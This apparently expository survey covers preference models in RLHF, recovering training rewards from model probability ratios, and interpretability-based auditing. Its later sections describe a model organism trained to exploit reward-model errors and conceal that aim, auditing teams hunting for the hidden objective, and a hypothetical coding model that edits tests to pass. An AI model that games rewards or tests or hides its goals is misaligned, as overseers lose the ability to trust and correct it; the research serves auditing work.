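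When judges compare stretches of behaviour instead of single answers, it is less obvious what the score should measure. Most methods assume that a judge prefers the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that judges instead prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour:

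regret of a stretch = value of its starting state − (total reward in the stretch + value of its final state)

Both values assume the best possible behaviour from that state onwards. The formula applies when each action has a certain result.

Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and gets a reward of -1 for every step. One clip shows it driving two steps further from the destination, and another shows it driving two steps closer.

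| | Two steps away | Two steps closer |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the final state | −12 | −8 |
| Regret | −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 | −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 |
| Probability that a judge of total reward prefers it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a judge of regret prefers it | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The two kinds of judge also treat luck differently. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of earning 11 or losing 10. Someone who prefers the higher total will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the win were worth 9, even though the safe action would then be better on average. For actions with uncertain results, Knox and colleagues measure regret as the difference between the value of the state and the value of the action, which does not depend on how the chance turned out. A judge who follows this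 rule prefers the risky action when the win is worth 11, even in a clip where it lost.

Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or total reward better describes how people judge routes. They taught online participants to drive a van around a grid, told them what everything was worth in dollars, and had them compare pairs of short routes. The researchers removed the data of people who misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could test both models directly. The average log loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, while guessing would give 0.69. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the route that improved the van's position more.

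Regret is therefore the better of the two models, but it predicts individual choices only modestly well. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour, which was difficult in this task. When the researchers used the comparisons to infer rewards, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, and the regret model did so more often with small samples.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why assuming that people judge by total reward often works even when they judge by regret. If people judge the van by regret, an observer who assumes total reward infers a reward of 0 for each step closer and −2 for each step away. This is the true reward after potential shaping, with Φ set to the value of each state, so the best route stays the same.

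The danger is that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no preference between clips of equal length, so comparing them cannot determine the constant. If 1.5 is added, a step closer to the destination earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so a van can gain 1 per round trip by shuttling back and forth without ever arriving. One remedy is to include clips that continue after the van has arrived and earn nothing from then on, which moves the constant towards the right value.

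In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned scores: treating them as rewards and taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which way did better from whether the agent could gain by moving in a loop.

For language models, developers usually treat each answer as complete in itself and ignore the rest of the conversation. Training is then the same whether the score measures how good the answer is or how good a decision it was to give it. The difference matters if developers add up the scores over a conversation. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but still be the best thing to write next, and an arbitrary constant added to every score would favour longer or shorter conversations, depending on its sign.

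### What the judge expects the agent to do

The regret model assumes the judge imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour the judge expects from the agent. In their main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but dangerous for a poor one.

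If b is the policy that the judge expects the agent to follow after training, the advantage of an action is

A_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)

where Q_b is the action value under b, and V_b is the expected total reward from following b straight away. The judge compares the discounted sums of these advantages:

P(the judge prefers clip 1) = σ(β × (sum of A_b over clip 1 − sum of A_b over clip 2))

Suppose a safe move earns 0, and a risky move earns 1 if the agent then plays well but loses 1 if it makes a mistake. If the judge thinks a mistake has probability 0.1, they value the risky move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and with β = 1 they prefer it with probability 0.69. If they think a mistake has probability 0.7, they value the move at −0.4 and prefer it with probability 0.40. In the second case, an observer who assumed that the judge imagined perfect play would conclude that the judge valued winning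 at −0.4, although they value it at 1.

The best belief for a judge to hold is an accurate one about what the agent will be able to do after training, which may be far from perfect. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the judge misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that any labelling of the same clips could produce. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 5. The proof assumes single-step clips, judges without noise and a policy that obeys every comparison. For several mistaken values, they put the largest error into the same formula. But a judge who overrates one action and underrates a better alternative could cause a loss above this limit.

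They tested the effect on a grid with cliffs, using simulated judges and an agent that made a fixed share of its moves at random. The table gives the average total reward after training.

| Random moves the judge expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
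| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four cases, the judge did best with an accurate belief about how often the agent moved at random. The exception was when 10% of the agent's moves were random, where a judge who expected none did better than one who expected the right number. Underestimating a perfect agent made the result much worse, while overestimating an agent that made 30% of its moves at random made only a small difference.

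To test whether beliefs affect real judges, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, either quickly or cautiously. After attention checks, the analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

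People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. People's written comments after the videos suggested that the crash had lowered their opinion of the car's skills. It may also have made them more nervous about driving in general, which would change their answers regardless of what they expected the car to do next.

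### Judges who are still learning

A judge's answers can change even when their goal and their view of the agent stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards in the van task and then tried to change how they compared routes. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, one group saw each route's total reward and another saw its regret. Both groups' answers shifted towards comparing routes by the quantity they were shown.

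Teaching people to calculate total reward or regret had a similar effect in groups of ten. When people moved to an unfamiliar task with different rewards, training in total reward still affected their answers, but training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards total reward, but asking about decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret.

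Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always lead to a better reward function. People who had learned to compare total rewards followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers produced near-optimal driving less often than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that comparisons of total reward cannot fully identify a reward function.

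These experiments show that instruction changes judgements when the rewards stay fixed, but they compare different groups instead of following one judge over time. For judgements that change over time, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the judge's state, z. The reward model then learns from the average:

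P(judges prefer y₁ to y₂) = average over states z of σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

They mainly address stress and distress, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements. The same equation can describe learning if z represents how well the judge understands the task.

Suppose new judges mistake length for helpfulness and prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one only 30% of the time. Once they understand the instructions, they prefer it 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. If 40% of the comparisons come from the early period, the correct answer is preferred 66% of the time overall, and the inferred gap is only 0.66. If 70% are early, it is preferred 48% of the time, and the wrong answer gets the higher score. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct these errors.

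An observer could give a judge's later answers more weight, or include in the reward model a rule for how the judge learns. For example, a judge's mistaken preference for longer responses could fade as they make more comparisons. This requires knowing who made each comparison and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available, but that judges' identities are recorded less reliably and their workload and earlier tasks are usually missing.

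The observer must also assume that the judge's later choices are closer to what the judge wants. A judge who switches from choosing long answers to choosing short ones may have come to understand the instructions, grown tired of reading or changed their taste. All three could produce the same sequence of choices.

### Evidence of drift is scarce

Few studies measure how people's preferences change while they compare language-model outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. They therefore used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, because both allow some comparisons between judgements by the same person.

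In PRISM, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. These results show that judgements can be unstable, but not whether they improve or worsen with practice.

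Other kinds of labelling provide some evidence that labellers change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records of people who each labelled 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session, and some of them seem to have stopped paying attention. This is a reason not to trust later answers automatically, although naming the object in a picture is very different from expressing a preference.

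*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) comes closer to measuring taste. Two people marked phrases in research papers that they found annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one person kept their original label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them marked 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so there was no sign of gradual learning during a session.

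None of these studies shows how quickly judges of language-model answers learn the task, or how much of a typical dataset is collected before they have learned it. Researchers could find out by repeating some comparisons at intervals and asking judges to explain any changes.

### What better fitting can repair

Liu and colleagues describe extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give each judge their own β, let β vary with the type of prompt, or fit different scores for different people. These extensions could correct the error in the earlier example, where careful and careless judges together made a large gap look small.

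How much the remaining errors matter depends partly on whose preferences the observer wants to estimate. Suppose 60% of judges slightly favour answer A and choose it with probability 0.6, while the rest strongly favour answer B and choose A with probability only 0.05. Overall, judges choose A 38% of the time, so a pooled reward model gives A the lower score even though most judges favour it. A richer model could represent both groups, but it would not determine how to weigh them.

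Liu and colleagues also describe a "doubly robust" method that combines a model of judges' preferences with a model of the reference policy, which is usually the language model before RLHF. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either model is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the loss depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 would contribute in proportion to 0.02. The method can protect against a wrong formula for judges' choices, but if the judges misunderstood the task, it will still recover the preferences they expressed.

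Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much harm imperfect judges can do. In each of K rounds, M judges compare an agent's attempt with one from a fixed reference policy. A judge's imperfection in a round is the difference between their probability of preferring the agent's attempt and an ideal judge's probability. If these differences add up to at most ω for each judge, Shi and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of

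√(K / M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the larger of the two terms. Treating all the labels as if they came from ideal judges can cause much higher regret, of order ω√K, up to a maximum of order K.

With 10,000 rounds, 25 judges and ω = 50, the first expression is 20 + 50 = 70, ignoring constants and logarithms, while ω√K is 5,000. Weighting the labels well can therefore prevent much harm. Increasing the number of judges to 100 reduces the total only from 70 to 60, because the ω term stays at 50.

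In this model, judges who learn do less harm than judges who stay slightly wrong. If the error in a judge's probability starts at 0.3 and falls steadily to 0 over 1,000 rounds, ω reaches about 150 and stops growing. With a permanent error of 0.05, ω reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing.

Discarding inconsistent judges is a simpler approach, but it can shift the overall judgements as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the judges rated content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not known whether this would produce a better reward model.

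### Errors that optimisation creates

A reward model can predict judges' choices well and still give bad results as a training target. Liu and colleagues separate the two problems by writing an answer's true usefulness as its score plus an error:

u(x, y) = r(x, y) + error(x, y)

Errors that average out over the judges' data may not average out after training, because training favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally useful answers, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score will be no more useful than the others, but its score will be too high by about 2.5 on average.

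Training also produces kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons, and the scores for these answers may be much less accurate. A language model that exploits these errors might write long or repetitive answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from where it started. They can also average the scores of several reward models, or subtract a penalty when a score is uncertain. Methods that skip the reward model and calculate the score from the change in the language model's probabilities usually still rely on the Bradley–Terry formula.

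Averaging reward models reduces errors that differ between models. If all the models learned from judges who mistook length for helpfulness, they would all score long answers higher, and a penalty for uncertainty might not help either. The language model could then earn high scores by writing long answers, even if the reward models predicted the judges' choices perfectly.

New comparisons of the trained model's answers can help tell these problems apart. If the original judges understand the task as they did before but reject answers that score highly, the reward model has failed to predict their preferences about the new answers. If they approve of the answers at first but change their minds once they understand the task better, the reward model may have predicted their original choices correctly, and the mistake was to treat those choices as settled preferences.

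## Inferring what a language model was trained for from its outputs

An outsider who wants to know what a language model was trained for usually has neither the judges' comparisons nor the reward model. If they have the language model from before and after training, they can treat the difference as a learner's update and work backwards to the reward. This requires a learning rule, as it did with the cyclist and the robots. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, mostly discuss IRL as a way to build rewards from human data. Using it to audit an already trained model is less common.

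### Reading a reward from two models

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. For a single prompt, the model with answer probabilities π(y) then maximises

average reward − β × sum over answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_before(y))

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A larger β makes rewards matter less, which is the opposite of its effect in the Boltzmann formula. The best possible policy is

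π_after(y) = π_before(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β × ln Z − β × sum over answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_after(y))

The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_after, so no other policy does as well. The observer can therefore recover the reward from the two models:

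r(y) = β × ln(π_after(y) / π_before(y)) + β × ln Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, used this link between policies and rewards to train models on preferences without a separate reward model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the link in reverse to infer a reward from a finished model. They note that β and the scale of the reward cannot be determined from the two models.

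The last term, β × ln Z, is the same for every answer to a prompt but can differ between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the best policy. An observer can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same medical question, but cannot tell whether rewards were generally higher for medical answers than for jokes.

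### One change and many possible rewards

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 0.10 to 0.344, and all the other answers become less likely by the same factor, falling from 0.90 to 0.656 in total. If training reached the optimum with β = 0.1, the answer's reward exceeds the others' by

0.1 × [ln(0.344 / 0.10) − ln(0.656 / 0.90)] = 0.1 × (1.235 + 0.316) = 0.155

Now suppose the developer used best-of-four sampling instead. The original model writes four answers to each prompt, and the new model learns to reproduce the one with the highest reward. If the reward ranks this answer first, it wins whenever it appears at least once among the four, which has probability

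1 − 0.90⁴ = 1 − 0.656 = 0.344

The rise is the same whether the answer wins by 0.001 or by 1,000. If the other answers are all tied, the two procedures produce identical models, so the observer could not tell them apart by collecting more outputs.

If the other answers are not tied, the penalty formula can also give misleading gaps between them. Suppose there are only two others, B and C, each with a starting probability of 0.45, and the reward ranks the first answer above B and B above C. C wins only if all four samples are C, so its probability falls to 0.45⁴ = 0.041, while B's rises to 0.615. An observer who assumes a penalty with β = 0.1 would infer that the first answer is 0.092 better than B, and B is 0.271 better than C. Those gaps depend on the starting probabilities and the number of samples, not on the sizes of the rewards, which could be 100, 1 and 0.99.

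A single round of best-of-four sampling can at most quadruple an answer's probability, so an observer can rule it out if any answer's probability has risen by more than that. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the divergence from the original model is also at most ln n − (n − 1)/n for n samples, which is 0.636 for four. A divergence below this limit doesn't identify the procedure, though. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far below the limit, and in the example with tied alternatives it is 0.217.

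The two procedures become more alike when answers are very long and the number of samples grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, in this extreme case and with a suitable β, the divergence between them per token (a word or part of a word) tends to zero. Four samples of a long answer are far too few for this result to apply.

Training may also have stopped after a few gradient steps, well short of any optimum. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the other answers as one alternative and give each of the two options its own parameter, as with the cyclist's routes. Without a penalty, each step raises the log-odds of the answer by

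2 × α × p × (1 − p) × margin

where α is the learning rate, p is the answer's current probability, and the margin is how much its reward exceeds the alternative's. The log-odds have to rise by 1.551 in total. With α = 1, a single step would need a margin of 1.551 / 0.18 = 8.6. Four steps would need only 1.49, partly because each step gets larger as p rises.

| Assumed training rule | Margin that explains the rise from 0.10 to 0.344 |
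|---|---|
| Optimum with a penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.155 |
| Optimum with a penalty, β = 1 | 1.55 |
| Best of four samples | Any positive number |
| One gradient step, α = 1 | 8.6 |
| Four gradient steps, α = 1 | 1.49 |
| 100 gradient steps, α = 1 | 0.053 |

All of these rules imply that the reward favoured the answer, so choosing the wrong one changes the inferred size of the reward but not its direction. The size matters if the observer wants to know how much accuracy the developer would have given up for politeness.

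### How closely real training follows the formula

Suppose two models are trained on one reward each, and a third is trained on the sum of those rewards. If training reaches the penalised optimum, the third model's log-ratio, ln(π_after / π_before), should equal the sum of the other two models' log-ratios, apart from a constant for each prompt. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) use this additivity to predict the result of training on a new reward. Because they know the rewards, their experiments also test the formula.

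Researchers trained small language models on 20 simple rewards, for qualities such as formality and varied vocabulary, using two methods. The first was GRPO, which trained each model on its own answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The second was DPO, which used fixed pairs of answers ranked by the reward. The researchers then combined the log-ratios to predict models trained on mixtures of the rewards. With GRPO, the predicted model was closer than the original model to the one actually trained on the mixture in all 32 cases. With DPO, this was true in only 13, although the predicted models still achieved most of the gain in reward. The formula therefore fitted GRPO much better than DPO, even though the individual rewards were the same.

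Both procedures also discard the scale of the reward, so even an observer who knew β could not tell a large reward from a small one. Hamidieh and colleagues had to adjust the strength of their predictions for this reason. The GRPO models' log-ratios varied in only about half as many independent ways as the rewards did. Different rewards had partly overlapping effects on the models, which makes it harder to infer which one a developer used. The researchers add that developers may use no penalty at all or may stop training before reaching the optimum.

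A log-ratio can be useful even if it isn't the exact reward. Feng and colleagues computed the log-ratio between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from before and after training on reasoning problems, then used it to train other models. One larger model already solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 51.3% for the small model after its training. Imitating the small model lowered the larger one's score to about 50%, while training on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The log-ratio therefore seems to separate what training encouraged from the small model's limitations. But many rewards could improve mathematical reasoning, so the gain does not show that the log-ratio was the original reward.

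The formula also returns a reward when there was no such training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can be described as a reward-trained version of any other. They applied this to Gemma and Llama, two separate families of models, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. In all 21 pairings, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". This reward describes a real difference between the models, but nobody made Llama by training Gemma on it.

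Christian and colleagues adjusted the log-ratio because very unlikely tokens distorted it. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, over five times that of the answer that rose from 0.10 to 0.344, although neither model would ever write the token in practice. They multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the rare token's score to about 0.000003 and the answer's to 0.274. The adjusted score is a better guide to differences that a user would notice, but it is no longer the reward in the formula.

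### Working from samples alone

Calculating a log-ratio requires the probability that each model assigns to an answer. An observer who has only text sampled from the two models must estimate the reward from that text.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Their IRL method then looked for a weighted sum of text features that scores the trained model's outputs above the original's, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order. This behavioural model assumes only that training improved the outputs by the reward's standard. Because it assumes so little, it is compatible with every rule in the table above, but it cannot determine the size of the reward. The researchers did not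 test any other behavioural model.

The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. The setup was favourable, because the method learned from a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences that represented perfect demonstrations. Both inferred rewards classified the comments slightly better than the original reward did. An exact copy of the original would have had the same accuracy as the original, so the test measures how well an inferred reward detects toxicity more than how closely it matches the reward used in training. When training had hardly changed the smaller model's toxicity, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

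To see how many rewards fit about equally well, Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the smaller model's inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the 60 classified comments well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.80, but they gave rewards of different sizes. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Since all 60 came from the same fitting process, many other rewards would probably do as well. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new task, but it is a limitation for an observer who wants to know which reward the developer used.

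Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and that the trained model's output y₁ beats the original model's output y₂ with probability

σ(a × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where a is a fixed number. This is the Bradley–Terry formula for judges' choices, applied as if someone had compared the two outputs and preferred the trained model's. Nobody had, since the researchers trained the models by PPO with a penalty. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, however. Suppose an observer has one output from each model but doesn't know which is which. If training reached the penalised optimum, the probability that y₁ came from the trained model is

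π_after(y₁) × π_before(y₂) / (π_after(y₁) × π_before(y₂) + π_before(y₁) × π_after(y₂)) = σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

This is the same formula with a = 1/β, so a wrong value of a would only rescale the inferred reward. The match requires that training reached that optimum. Bou and colleagues did not try any other likelihood.

When the training goal was to reduce toxicity, the inferred reward scored the trained model's output above the original model's in 75% of pairs for the model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for the one with 8 billion. When the goal was helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both. Even the true reward might not reach 100%, because a trained model sometimes writes a worse answer than the original.

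Bou and colleagues also processed the data in five rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one. This made the distribution far narrower than a single round did, with the logarithm of its spread falling from −196 to −897, but accuracy was 75.2% instead of 76.0%. The observer became much more certain about the reward without getting better at ranking the outputs. Every candidate in the distribution uses the same likelihood and features, so the distribution's width cannot reflect doubt about either.

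The extra rounds did matter when Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train a new model. A model trained on the reward from the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words by having almost no content. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the trained model is the penalised optimum. They show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. With enough data, the score the network learns for each answer is the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This holds however the developer trained the model, but interpreting the score as a reward requires the penalty assumption.

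The researchers tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. When they trained a new model on the inferred reward, a separate language model preferred its answers to the original trained model's 46 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. They varied the amount of data, the size of the network and the underlying language model, but not the assumed training rule.

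These results show that the method works when its assumption is roughly right. To find out what happens when it isn't, researchers could train a model on one known reward by several procedures, including best-of-four sampling and a short run of gradient steps, and apply the same inference to each resulting model. Checking whether the inferred and true rewards agree on which of two answers is better would be a poor measure for this test, because it ignores the size of the differences. In the example with answers B and C, the inferred reward ranks all three answers correctly, but the differences between its scores are unrelated to the true differences.

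### The training reward and the current goal

Even an exact reconstruction of the training reward would not be enough to determine what the model now pursues. The log-ratio measures only what training changed, and the model's behaviour also depends on how it behaved before that training.

In the first example, the trained model still gives the other answers 65.6% of the time. If they are really a single alternative, an observer who treats the current model as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would infer that it values the alternative more than the first answer, by ln(0.656 / 0.344) = 0.646. An observer who compares the model with its earlier version would infer that the training reward favoured the first answer. Both can be correct, because the first inference is about the model's present choices and the second is about its training. It is unclear whether a tendency from the original model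 counts as a goal or is closer to the habits in Collins's experiments.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) infers an agent's present values instead of its training reward. It represents each situation by features from inside the model, and assumes the agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, according to the value of the situation each action leads to. The method does not need an earlier version of the model. But inferring the training reward from these values would require a further assumption about how training produced them.

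The training reward can also differ from what the developer or the judges wanted. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences, starting from different language models. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom". A perfect reconstruction of either reward would therefore include a preference that came partly from the language model it was built on.

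Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify a language model's goals, but they mainly test whether the inferred reward separates toxic from harmless text and whether it can replace the original reward in training. Beigi and colleagues say that their method needs only to recover a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward. Such a reward may explain the model's behaviour on familiar prompts but fail to do so on new ones.

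For example, suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model might learn to write correct code, or it might learn to make the tests pass by any means. If it can't edit the tests during training, both goals could produce the same outputs and the same log-ratios. An observer could then give the model a problem where it can edit the tests. If it edits them, it was probably not aiming only at correct code. If it doesn't, it may be aiming at correct code, or it may not have detected that it could edit them.

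## What the inside of a trained model adds

An observer who can inspect the coding model's internals may be able to tell whether it aims for correct code or passing tests without waiting for a problem where it can edit the tests. They could look for internal representations of correct code and of passing tests, and check which one affects what the model writes. If this worked reliably, the observer could identify the goal from the finished model without knowing how training produced it. So far, internal evidence has been more useful for deciding where to look than for establishing what the model is aiming for.

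### Features, probes and weights

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of activations, which in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers. Each number usually helps to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + …

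Each pattern v is a feature, f is how active it is at that moment, and b is a constant. Most f values are zero. People or other language models name the autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate them most.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a quantity, such as the chance that an answer will be correct, and trains a small model to predict it from the trained model's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the trained model may not use it. The observer can also subtract the weights before training from the weights after it to see what training changed.

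### Forty-seven habits or one aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a known goal so they could test ways of finding it. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 made-up documents that presented these errors as real findings. The model learned the claims but hardly acted on them.

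Next, they taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by having it imitate answers that did so and then through 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for each one it exploited. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

From this training, the model could have learned either 47 separate habits or a general aim to do whatever reward models score highly. Both would earn the same training rewards, so the log-ratio between the models before and after training could not distinguish them.

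The other five errors could. For example, the model's training text included the claim that reward models score poems higher when they end with a rhyme about the task itself. Marks and colleagues removed from the imitation data any answers where one of the five could have applied, and they did not reward the model for exploiting them. A model that had learned only 47 habits would therefore not be expected to exploit these five. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

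| Stage | 47 rewarded errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. When the researchers left out the documents, the rate for the held-out errors ended at 20%, so most of the rise depended on what the model had read.

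The learning rule is another possible explanation. The reward applied to whole answers, and an algorithm like REINFORCE makes everything in a rewarded answer more likely. If an answer happened to contain both a rewarded error and a held-out one, training would strengthen both. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Since most documents discussed only one error, they argue that if the two kinds of error did tend to occur together, it was probably because the model already connected both with reward models.

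A further test avoids this problem. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a fondness for the word "riveting", and asked about a different article. After training, the model was more likely to adopt the new behaviour if the article attributed the preference to reward models than if it attributed it to mathematicians or academic reviewers. The gap was close to zero in the original model. A smaller gap also appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

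Together, these tests suggest that the model has a general aim rather than a list of habits. But they only test behaviour, and the researchers could not have designed them without knowing which errors training had rewarded.

### The same answers under two learning rules

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and compared two ways of learning from the same high-scoring answers. One version imitated them, and the other used DPO to learn from the difference between them and low-scoring answers. After this stage of training, both versions exploited the rewarded errors more often than before. The DPO version also exploited the held-out errors more often, while the imitating version exploited them less often.

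The researchers suggest that their filter missed some answers where a held-out error could have appeared but did not. A model trained to imitate these answers would learn to leave the error out. DPO trains only on the differences between the two answers in a pair, so a pair in which neither answer contains the error does not train the model to avoid it.

So an observer who knew the reward and had seen the high-scoring answers would still need to know the learning rule to predict whether the model would generalise. Even the DPO version may have a narrower aim than the original model. When the researchers used news articles to describe new errors, it favoured those attributed to reward models only slightly, by an amount chance could explain.

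### Four teams look for the goal

Marks and colleagues gave their own model to four teams who did not know its goal or how the model had acquired that goal. The teams had to explain why the model ended poems with rhymes about the task and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, in which one document in 10,000 came from the invented set.

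| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature about reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Features, and answers that the team started for the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Answers that the team started for the model, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Model's outputs only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

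One researcher reached the solution fastest, by checking which features were active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of those features was most active on the invented documents. Team 3 used only the model's outputs and the data. It found the documents partly by accident, because the same made-up name appeared in two places, but the model's answers had already pointed the team towards reward models.

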